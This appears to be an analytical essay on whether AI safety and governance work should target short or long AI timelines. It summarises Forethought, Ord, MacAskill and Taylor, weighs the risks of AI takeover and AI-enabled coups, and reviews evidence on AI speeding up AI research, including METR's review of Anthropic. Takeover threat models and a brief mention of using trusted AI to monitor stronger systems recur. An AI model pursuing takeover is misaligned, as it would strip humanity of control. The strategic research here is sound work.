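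The figure of 1,000 requires effort to grow by more than 55% every year for two decades. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which is closely linked to AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, the 20-year scenario would receive about 9 to 42 times as much work as the five-year one, or 4 to 12 times as much per decade of difference. Halving the per-decade factor for tractability gives a discount of roughly two- to sixfold, close to the second commenter's guess. The discount would be steeper if governments and companies also got involved on a large scale.

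### Which work moves forward

A steep discount favours work that can take effect within a year or two. Delaney's example is policy and governance inside AI companies. Forethought adds detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. Briefing current officeholders also becomes more useful, because they would have to act. To guard against coups, for instance, a company could write rules about who may give its strongest systems secret instructions, and officials could agree how to respond if an employee reported a breach.

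Campos (2022), in *AGI timelines in governance*, reached a similar conclusion. He thought that if AGI came before 2030, there was an 85% chance that an organisation already trying to build it would be the one to succeed, so he favoured improving governance and attitudes to security inside those companies. He was also 70% confident that national policy would not have strong effects by then. Delaney is more hopeful about government and thinks US policy work matters on almost every timeline.

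Short timelines make work that takes years to have an effect less attractive. A 16-year-old inspired in 2027 to study AI policy may not start a first job until the 2030s. Forethought's other examples are supporting candidates for junior political offices, who need years to reach more influential ones, and building an AI safety community in China. Delaney would leave policy in middle powers mostly to people planning for longer timelines. Founding an institution is also hard to justify if its staff will barely have learned to work together before the decisive choices are made.

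Delaney thinks people who agree on the forecast should still do different work, with company employees and senior officials concentrating on very short timelines and school students on longer ones. Levin isn't sure that the AI safety field's current division of effort is far from what his weights imply, so his calculation may justify much of what people already do rather than a large further shift.

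### Challenges other than AI takeover

Most of these arguments were developed with AI takeover in mind. The objection Greenblatt takes most seriously is that much of the effort should go into improving futures in which people avoid takeover, and that this work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doubts both claims but is very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor accept the second claim, but whether it holds depends on the challenge.

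Neglectedness favours early scenarios only if a problem will attract much more work later, which is more likely for AI takeover than for digital minds. If digital minds received only twice as much attention in later scenarios, Cotton-Barratt's original calculation would give 0.22 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.66, which is below 1, so work on the later scenarios would be worth more.

Predictability helps most in preparing for coups, because people already know which companies could build the necessary AI and which officials could misuse it. Predictability helps less with questions that arise late in takeoff, such as how to divide distant galaxies, because even a very early takeoff would transform the world before anyone had to answer them.

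The higher risk of AI takeover in early scenarios can count against work on other challenges. Suppose the risk is 40% if AI automates AI research by 2027 and 10% if that takes until 2045. Work that matters only if AI doesn't take over would have to improve the future 1.5 times as much in the early scenario to be as valuable as in the later one.

Work on coups may pass this test. Taylor estimates the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 7% for 2045. If the same effort could halve either risk, it would be worth 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 percentage points in the early scenario and 0.9 × 3.5 = 3.2 in the later one, where 0.6 and 0.9 are the chances of avoiding AI takeover. But her estimate for extreme concentration of power anywhere, which includes the chance that China takes the lead, is 24% for 2027 and 25% for 2045. Halving those risks would be worth 7.2 points early and 11.3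 later. The case for focusing on short timelines is therefore much stronger for people working on safeguards within the United States than for those trying to prevent concentration of power worldwide.

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens (2025) doubts that research can solve most non-alignment problems on short timelines. He argues that some resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years, and that failing at even one could be catastrophic. He would rather people worked on raising the chance that someone eventually solves them all. He would prefer to do this by pausing AI development, though he doubts that a pause is achievable or that humans would use the time well, since most care little about subjects such as the welfare of AI systems.

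If Dickens is right, short timelines make these problems more urgent but not more tractable, which undermines Greenblatt's case for focusing on them. But one commenter replied that if humans can solve the problems, human-level AI should be able to solve them too. Another, who was researching inequality and concentration of power, also wanted a global pause. They didn't know how to help bring one about, but could see ways to reduce the problem they were studying. Dickens's pessimism is also more convincing for moral philosophy than for coups, because a company can stop an executive from secretly controlling its AI without first settling a 300-year-old philosophical question.

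Influence over AI companies may be the best reason to focus on short timelines when working on digital minds. MacAskill and Taylor point out that many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, so those companies are more likely to consider unusual concerns such as AI sentience. They expect this influence to shrink if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead. Persuading a company to adopt provisional protections for its AI systems may therefore be easier now than in 2040, even if researchers still disagree about which systems are conscious.

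Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI takes longer to arrive, and usually to do little harm. That seems plausible for provisional company rules, which staff can revise as they learn more, but less plausible for treaties, because one that diplomats rush to finish by 2028 could still bind countries in 2045.

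## The case for planning across long and uncertain timelines

In a rough research note for Forethought in January 2026, MacAskill and Taylor accept that some work on preventing AI takeover should focus on short timelines. For other challenges, they tentatively recommend focusing on scenarios at least ten years away.

### Three dates for automated AI research

MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, takeoff comes mostly from software improvements and is fast enough that one company or government might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that nobody else could resist whoever held it. People in AI safety would have plenty of money from their investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

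If automation takes until 2035, an American developer would probably still achieve it first. But investors might have lost faith in AI for a while, and new companies or a government project might have overtaken today's leaders. China would have a substantial chance of leading, especially if it had learned to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. AI as capable as that of early 2026 would have had almost a decade to spread, so officials would be used to it, and some of its effects on propaganda and biological risk would already be visible.

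By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead in AI. People in AI safety would have had almost 20 more years to learn and build up resources. But they might struggle to find good uses for their money if the field had become crowded or most AI development had moved to China.

MacAskill and Taylor expect a later takeoff to be slower. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips, or helping produce more of them. Developers will probably automate the fastest of these processes first, so an early takeoff is more likely to be fast. A late takeoff would also suggest that each improvement in AI is difficult or expensive, which would slow takeoff.

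### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

The note separates trajectory impact from takeover impact, which is the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, combines the two:

**Total gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

P is the chance of avoiding takeover, and K is how good the future is if people avoid it, from 0 (no better than after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable). P₀ and K₀ are the values without the extra effort, and P₁ and K₁ are those with it. The first term is takeover impact, and the second is trajectory impact.

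Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 60% chance of avoiding takeover and that the future would then be worth 0.2, where the best possible future is worth 1. Raising the chance to 65% adds 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the expected value. Raising the value of the future to 0.22 instead adds 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. The second change is smaller but adds slightly more, because avoiding takeover would lead to a future worth only a fifth of the best one.

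### What the future is worth by default

To compare takeover work across the three dates, MacAskill and Taylor needed to estimate K₀ for each. They assumed almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, so K₀ is roughly the chance of reaching such a future. They then broke this chance into steps, each conditional on the earlier ones going well.

Control of nearly all the world's resources must not end up with fewer than 20 people, and no other catastrophe must derail civilisation. Enough people must start with values that careful reflection would turn into good ones. That reflection must not go wrong, and people with different values must strike bargains that suit them all. MacAskill and Taylor left out other factors because they had no strong view on how those would vary between the dates.

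| Chance of | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Sound reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
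| **Value of the future, as printed** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Multiplying Taylor's estimates gives 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21 for 2027 and 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27 for 2035. Her 2045 estimates multiply to about 0.157, although the note gives 0.14. The corrected figure makes the 2035 future about 1.75 times as valuable as the 2045 one, rather than 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 estimates multiply to 0.042, very close to the printed 0.043. Neither correction changes which date ranks highest.

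These figures measure how much value preventing a takeover would save. The 2035 future is worth about 1.3 times as much as the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates, and about 1.5 times as much by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.3 points, using Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 points, using MacAskill's. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would exceed that threshold. They doubt that funders would, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully at short notice.

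The fall after 2035 comes mainly from assumptions about China. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If China gains one, she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. A decisive Chinese advantage therefore accounts for about 25 percentage points of that risk in 2045, compared with about 2.5 for a decisive US advantage.

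Her 50% figure affects the result less than one might expect. Halving it would raise her chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power in 2045 from 75% to about 85%, but would raise the value of the future only to about 0.18. China also influences the less explicit guesses lower in the table. MacAskill expects that if China has the advantage, power will end up in fewer hands even if it isn't concentrated in 20 people, which makes it less likely that anyone in power has good enough values. This accounts for most of his drop after 2035. More than half of Taylor's drop comes from reflection and bargaining, where China is only one of her concerns. MacAskill also mentions her argument in the other direction, that state control of information might protect people from dangerously persuasive ideas spread by AI.

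MacAskill and Taylor say that many of their numbers are guesses and that the framework matters more than the figures. They had expected longer timelines to look better, and they say that using a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. Someone more hopeful than they are about a Chinese lead, or more worried about an American one, could reasonably reverse the ranking of 2027 and 2045.

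### Why other challenges may suit later scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor think the chance of avoiding takeover is higher if timelines are longer, and that this increases trajectory impact. More people and money will have gone into preventing takeover, and researchers will know more. If capabilities grow slowly, developers can also use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones.

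But today's methods might be unusually safe. Current systems learn first from human writing, so they already understand human values when developers train them to act on those values. If advanced AI takes longer to develop, it may come from a different method, perhaps one that starts by training systems to win strategy games. MacAskill and Taylor take this possibility seriously but still expect lower overall risk on longer timelines.

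MacAskill and Taylor cannot tell whether people could improve the future more in early scenarios or late ones. An extra 8 to 18 years of philosophy, mathematics and other research could reveal better options. In-depth research on AI-enabled coups and on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI little by little, is only a few years old. But in late scenarios, concerned outsiders will probably have less influence over AI companies than they do now. MacAskill and Taylor therefore base their choice on the chance of avoiding takeover, and tentatively recommend aiming at dates such as 2045.

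This is a weak reason for an optimist such as MacAskill. If the risk of takeover were 10% in an early scenario and 1% in a late one, work on other challenges would be only 1.1 times as likely to matter in the late scenario (0.99 ÷ 0.90). A small advantage in access to AI companies could outweigh that. For a pessimist who expects a 70% risk early and 40% late, the work would be twice as likely to matter in the late scenario (0.6 ÷ 0.3). The argument is therefore strongest for people who have the most reason to work on preventing takeover instead.

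MacAskill and Taylor deliberately leave out how likely each date is, so their recommendation covers only part of the decision. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is four times as likely as the 2045 one should still favour 2027 unless effort achieves more than four times as much in 2045. Both ratios above are well below four. One commenter on the note thought people in the field give too little attention to medium and long timelines, perhaps for social reasons. If so, an extra person working on those timelines might achieve considerably more than these ratios suggest.

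### Early work for late scenarios

The recommendation need not contradict Forethought's 2025 argument that the possibility of a fast takeoff makes early preparation necessary. Even if slow takeoffs offer more leverage, people may still need to start early, because work can become useful long after it is done. For example, a scholar who starts a field in 2027 may be preparing for decisions that governments will make in 2045.

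Suppose diplomats could do the groundwork for an agreement either now or in 2035. The following numbers are invented.

| | Early, fast takeoff | Late, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding AI takeover | 60% | 90% |
| Improvement in the future if diplomats start now | 2 points | 4 points |
| Improvement if they start in 2035 | 0 points | 3 points |
| **Trajectory impact of starting now** | **1.2 points** | **3.6 points** |
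| **Part that they would lose by waiting until 2035** | **1.2 points** | **0.9 points** |

The groundwork does three times as much good in the late scenario, but diplomats who started in 2035 could still achieve most of that good. In the early scenario, starting in 2035 would be too late. So a late scenario can offer more leverage overall even though an early one gives a stronger reason to begin now.

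This also means that we can't infer much about when to begin from a target date of 2045. The treaty from the lead-time model takes six years even without AI help, so diplomats could start it in 2035 and still finish well before 2045. Other work for late scenarios has to start sooner because its results build on each other. A student who takes an interest in AI policy in 2027 could be a senior official by 2045 and have trained many others, which would be impossible for a student recruited in 2044.

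MacAskill and Taylor similarly write that people cannot postpone all the work that is valuable on long timelines without losing something, and that starting now is often useful.

### Forecasts that span decades

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of AI timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with about a 10% chance on each side.

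Ord gives two reasons for such wide uncertainty. Well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that everyone else is mistaken. Many of them are also very unsure themselves. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gave an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reads that forecast as giving a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

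One reader objected that Ord's definition is too vague, since people could argue for years about whether AI was capable of taking over. Ord replied that he wanted to forecast the deadline by which work has to pay off. Using a more measurable threshold, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, would also require forecasting how that threshold relates to the deadline, and people might argue about the last 1% of jobs.

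Disagreement among experts supports a wide range of timelines, but it doesn't show that 2038 is the right median. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin 2026) describes many experts changing their views within months as evidence of faster progress accumulated. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Ord still gave 2038 as his median in July 2026. Someone who moves the median several years earlier can keep the long tail, but should expect long projects to lose more of their value.

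Ord warns governments against picking whichever credible date for AGI is most convenient. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he compares their position to that of a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan for an early eruption. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because they would take too long to build if it waited for clearer signs. For coups, the immediate precaution might be a company's rules on who can secretly instruct its AI, and the longer-term one might be laws that give courts and legislatures real oversight of the AI that governments use.

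### Preparing for a different world

Work aimed at 2035 has to suit a world nobody can predict in detail. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects little change in the president, leading companies or technologies. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. A market crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, and China might have overtaken the West in chips after 13 years of export controls pushed it to build its own industry. Unemployment could be above 10%, making voters much more willing to restrict AI.

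Ord concludes that people should put less effort into plans that depend on the details of today's politics, and should seriously consider some plans that would be impossible now. He also advises against compromising one's principles to please whoever currently runs the companies or the government. For example, a safeguard against coups that depends on the goodwill of a particular chief executive could be worthless in 2035, while a legal duty on any developer of sufficiently powerful AI might still work, though it would be harder to write.

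Preparing for late scenarios also means keeping the public's trust until then. Ord worries that people hear a single year as a promise and stop listening when it passes. One reader of his essay thought *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI takes off that year, would have been wiser to use a later date, because many people will dismiss its warnings if 2027 passes without a takeoff. One of the scenario's authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that changing the date would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. Ord suggested telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

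### Projects that need years

Ord once decided not to write another book because he thought it would come out too late, but he now thinks he overestimated this problem. A book takes about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and to find readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

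By the same reasoning, a three-year project keeps about 90% of its value and a twelve-year project about 50%, because transformative AI might arrive first. People with shorter timelines would apply larger discounts. Under Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, a book would keep only half its value if transformative AI came immediately after that automation. Even a discount that large might not matter much, because Ord thinks some long projects could have 10 or 100 times as much impact as the alternatives. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

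A simple discount works less well for projects that grow by compounding. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. If membership had grown at a steady rate from the two founders, it would have grown about 65% a year, reaching only about 24 members after five years and 800 after twelve. A takeoff after twelve years would have left the project at less than 10% of its eventual size, even though most of the 17 years had passed. On Ord's current forecast, a similar project starting today has less than an even chance of having 17 years to grow.

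Ord also gives the example of AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, which Ord had not heard of. It now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord's book *The Precipice* also inspired many people to work on existential risks. But his examples are all successes, and many organisations, fields and books never attract much interest. Someone choosing a long project should allow for the risk that it fails for ordinary reasons before allowing for the risk that AI arrives too soon.

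Founding fields may be especially valuable for non-alignment challenges because some of these challenges have so few specialists. A field of space governance or digital minds could grow for a decade before its questions became urgent. AI might do most of the research by then, but people would still need to understand enough to judge its answers, and officials would need to know whom to ask. Relationships between officials and specialists take people years to build, which makes them a better reason to found a field early than the papers it might produce.

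### If AGI arrives after 2030

Even if AGI is a long way off, some of the challenges can arrive sooner. A forum essay by someone who leads AI automation projects at an engineering consultancy considers how Forethought's challenges would change if AGI came after 2030, or even 30 years from now. The writer argues that five would still appear in weaker forms: destructive technologies, concentration of power, entrenched values, competitive pressure, and the question of who benefits from abundance. Today's AI already helps governments watch their opponents, and a few companies control the most capable models.

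The writer estimates that the consultancy could automate 50–60% of its tasks and services with existing models, given a year or two to integrate them. This is one person's judgement about one firm, but it suggests how much could change before AGI.

On this view, mishandling the weaker problems makes the later ones harder. Weaker problems can give people warning of stronger ones, and they can also change who has power when the stronger ones arrive. If automation enriches a small group in the 2030s, that group will have more power to resist sharing the much larger gains from AGI. If governments use the same years to build a fair system of taxes and income support, they will be able to expand it when those gains arrive.

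Ord concludes that timelines affect how urgently people should act and where they should put resources, but not what ultimately needs doing. That seems right for broad goals such as preventing tyranny, but less convincing for methods, given how much he expects politics and the AI industry to change. The essay also leaves out digital minds and space resources. Present-day AI puts less pressure on governments to deal with these issues, so they will probably stay neglected unless people deliberately prepare for them.

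### Dividing the work

Ord wants people to specialise so that somebody is covering each plausible period, rather than everyone hedging across every date. He thinks those who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a senior position over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first. He accepts that some of them will feel foolish if it does, but points out that a good bet can still turn out badly.

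He thinks governments do far too little about the possibility that AI arrives soon. He suspects that people already working on AI's risks have the opposite problem, and have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date. In a related forum discussion, one participant thought the community's median forecast was reasonable and that only certain organisations had gone to extremes. Another replied that even if the median is right, people prepare too little for the half of cases in which AI takes longer.

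Dickens disagreed with Ord's account of the community. He argued that people who took short timelines seriously would put less effort into solving alignment and more into gaining time. He also said he had seen almost no research on how to solve non-alignment problems if timelines were short. Much of what Ord says is compatible with this, since people working on alignment may focus too much on early dates while those working on other challenges assume they have decades. In that case, some researchers on non-alignment challenges should give more weight to short timelines, even if the wider community should give more weight to long ones.

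Specialisation also requires someone to notice the gaps. Ord says he isn't sure how people currently divide their effort, because the full range of work is hard to see. A researcher who chooses a ten-year project on the assumption that others are covering the next two years could easily be wrong. Ord wants funders and career advisers to consider the overall balance of work, since they can steer money and people towards periods that too few people are preparing for.

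## How fast takeoff is likely to be

Anyone choosing between early and late scenarios needs to know roughly how long people would have to respond in each. That time depends on how quickly AI can improve AI, and on whether scarce chips, slow experiments or cautious customers hold the process back.

### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development through software, chip design and chip production. Each of the three forms a feedback loop, because the improved AI then does the next round of work.

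The software loop is the quickest because a company can try a new training method within days or weeks on chips it already owns, then use it in all its data centres. A new chip design must be manufactured and installed before it is useful, and a new factory takes years to build. Forethought also expects AI-run industry to grow fairly gradually at first, because people will have to help build the first capable robots. A takeoff that depended on factories would therefore last years, and officials could watch the construction.

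### What the software loop needs

Automating research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. In one of Forethought's examples, the first AI researchers build a generation that performs twice as well as they do, but that generation achieves only a 1.5-fold improvement in the next, and progress soon fades.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

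**2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table shows the size of this effect if the first doubling takes six months, a figure made up for illustration.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.2 years |
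| 3 | 3.8 months | 1.3 years |

The treaty that takes 3.3 years with AI help would be ready in time if r were 1, but not if it were 1.5. If the first doubling took two months instead of six, every time in the table would be a third as long, and ten doublings at an r of 1.5 would take under nine months. Even the treaty that diplomats had mostly negotiated beforehand, which needs another 0.8 years, would then be slightly late.

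Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the feedback from automating AI R&D could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought reports that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance in various kinds of software, but it gives only about even odds that an AI-driven software feedback loop would make progress accelerate. One reason for caution is that past growth in the number of researchers usually came with more computing power for experiments. In a takeoff on existing chips, the number of AI researchers would grow without that increase in computing power.

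The loop must also level off eventually, but this may not give people much more time. Forethought cites a very rough estimate that language models learn 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, measured by the computation a brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings in efficiency. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the first ten doublings would take 26 months and the other seven just over two months. Most of the efficiency gain would come in those last two months, after two years that might have seemed manageable.

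### Fast progress without the software loop

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that a century of progress in a decade doesn't require a software loop. In their 2025 Forethought paper, they estimate that each year companies can run about ten times as many AI systems of a given ability on the same chips, and the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold. Together, these give 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

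They describe this as growing 600 times faster, because an annual increase of 2,400% is 600 times one of 4%. Doubling times give a better sense of the difference. At these rates, AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as often.

This growth is easy to miss at first. If AI starts out doing 1% as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold each year, total research grows by only about a quarter in the first year, then almost sixfold in the second.

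In their more cautious scenario, power shortages stop the largest training runs from growing just as AI matches human researchers, and no software feedback loop begins. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade. They estimate that a century of progress would require roughly a thousandfold increase, and raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The growth in the cautious scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

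The argument depends on AI matching human researchers at nearly all cognitive research tasks, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect within two decades. It also depends on companies devoting a significant share of their AI labour to research, and on extra thinking being able to make up for limited laboratory work. In response to doubts about laboratory work, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that average progress across fields could still be very high even if medicine and particle physics made none. AI could also reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and use the equivalent of millions of years of human labour to choose the most useful experiments.

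For people trying to respond, however, which fields speed up matters more than the average rate of progress. A century's progress in mathematics and computing could transform cyberattacks within a few years but leave asteroid mining almost as impractical as before. The argument is therefore a strong reason to expect little time to respond to problems that arise from software, and a weaker one for problems that depend on new machines. The rapid change it describes also lasts a decade, so governments that noticed a problem early could still finish a treaty that takes three or four years.

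Later estimates suggest that one of the inputs was too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability to a third each year. Epoch AI, a research group, has since estimated a reduction to about a sixth. If running costs also fell correspondingly faster, AI research effort would grow about 50-fold a year instead of 25-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly reduction in the computation needed to match abilities that other models already have. This is better evidence of how soon others could copy a dangerous capability than of how fast the leading company will advance.

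### Evidence from inside AI companies

The most detailed direct evidence by late 2026 about how much AI was speeding up AI research came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

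A doubling in the pace of AI progress doesn't prove that AI caused it. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to more training by trial and error. Anthropic's models improved sharply in early 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible explanations besides a feedback loop, including that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had made an unusually large one-time increase in training compute.

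METR's later work makes some of these explanations less likely. The faster growth continued for a year, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain. METR estimates 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyses the scores, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The index covers tasks with clear specifications, which are the easiest for AI to learn. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure.

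By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

Seven weeks after the first Gemini 4 model came out, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that he didn't claim this process could run without people.

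These statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. Google also released four models in five weeks, but a company can release more versions of a model without improving its best one faster. The October report is better evidence about the overall pace because it used a measured trend, though it can't rule out an acceleration that began afterwards. Anthropic may just be speeding up more than its competitors. That would still be worrying, because a feedback loop at one company could give it a lead over everyone else.

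Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, separately wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Both points support the idea that software can drive rapid progress without much larger training runs.

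We can't tell from Kaplan's record how much of that software AI invented. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it could miss much of the progress that matters for automating research. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the software loop.

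### Whether the acceleration will compound

If AI is already doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than that, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on software and on the computing power used in training. Suppose software normally contributes two units of progress a year and computing power contributes one. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total from three units to six requires software to contribute five, or 2.5 times as many as before.

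Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so progress would rise with the square root of labour. Making software progress 2.5 times faster with the same chips would then take 2.5² = 6.25 times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times, because the company has already used up some of the easier ideas and must sustain the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

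The same assumptions show what further acceleration would require, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace compared with the old rate | Software progress needed | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| 4 times | 5.5 times | 30 times |
| 8 times | 11.5 times | 132 times |

Cotra says that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. A crude calculation gives a similar answer. Anthropic made its last two years' worth of progress in one year. If each further two years' worth took half as long as the one before, the next would take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, for a total of one year.

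The table suggests that the extrapolation could fail at the step from four to eight times the old pace. Going from double to quadruple the old pace would require about five times as much effective labour, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's 25-fold annual growth would supply in six months. The next doubling would require another 4.4-fold increase in three months, but 25-fold annual growth would supply only a 2.2-fold increase in that time. To stay on schedule, the growth of AI labour would have to speed up. It might, since better software lets a company run more AI researchers, but that is the same uncertain feedback effect that r describes.

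Some work may also be hard to automate. Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried to estimate from the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced how much faster they had become. If researchers used to spend half their time on something other than coding, and every project needed both kinds of work, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects they finished. One participant in the discussion said AI let their team test more product ideas at lower cost, but they found good ones about as often as before.

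METR similarly found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. A further speed-up therefore seems more likely than not, but the evidence for an explosion within a year depends on extending one company's trend far beyond what METR measured.

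### Delays in the outside world

Even a rapid software loop would begin inside a few data centres. An AI system may be very good at problems whose answers a computer can check but still need a long time to become a competent diplomat, hospital manager or civil servant. Those jobs depend on unwritten knowledge and other people's trust, and feedback takes months. Forethought acknowledges that high benchmark scores don't make AI an expert worker, because real research involves choosing between vague directions, coordinating with colleagues and waiting for experiments.

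This delay gives people more time to respond to problems that come from widespread use, such as handing over government work to AI. It helps much less with problems that a developer could cause on its own, such as a coup. It could also postpone AI's help with treaties and public administration, so people might have to do most of that work without it.

People outside the companies may also learn about AI progress late. The charts Kaplan published include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 points out that the November model scores well above Anthropic's strongest released model. A government that judged progress by public products would underestimate how far AI had advanced.

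Checking whether a company has reached a warning threshold also takes time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress were twice as fast as before, AI would advance in that time as much as it used to in nearly eight months, which is a serious delay for any plan that relies on an agreed trigger.

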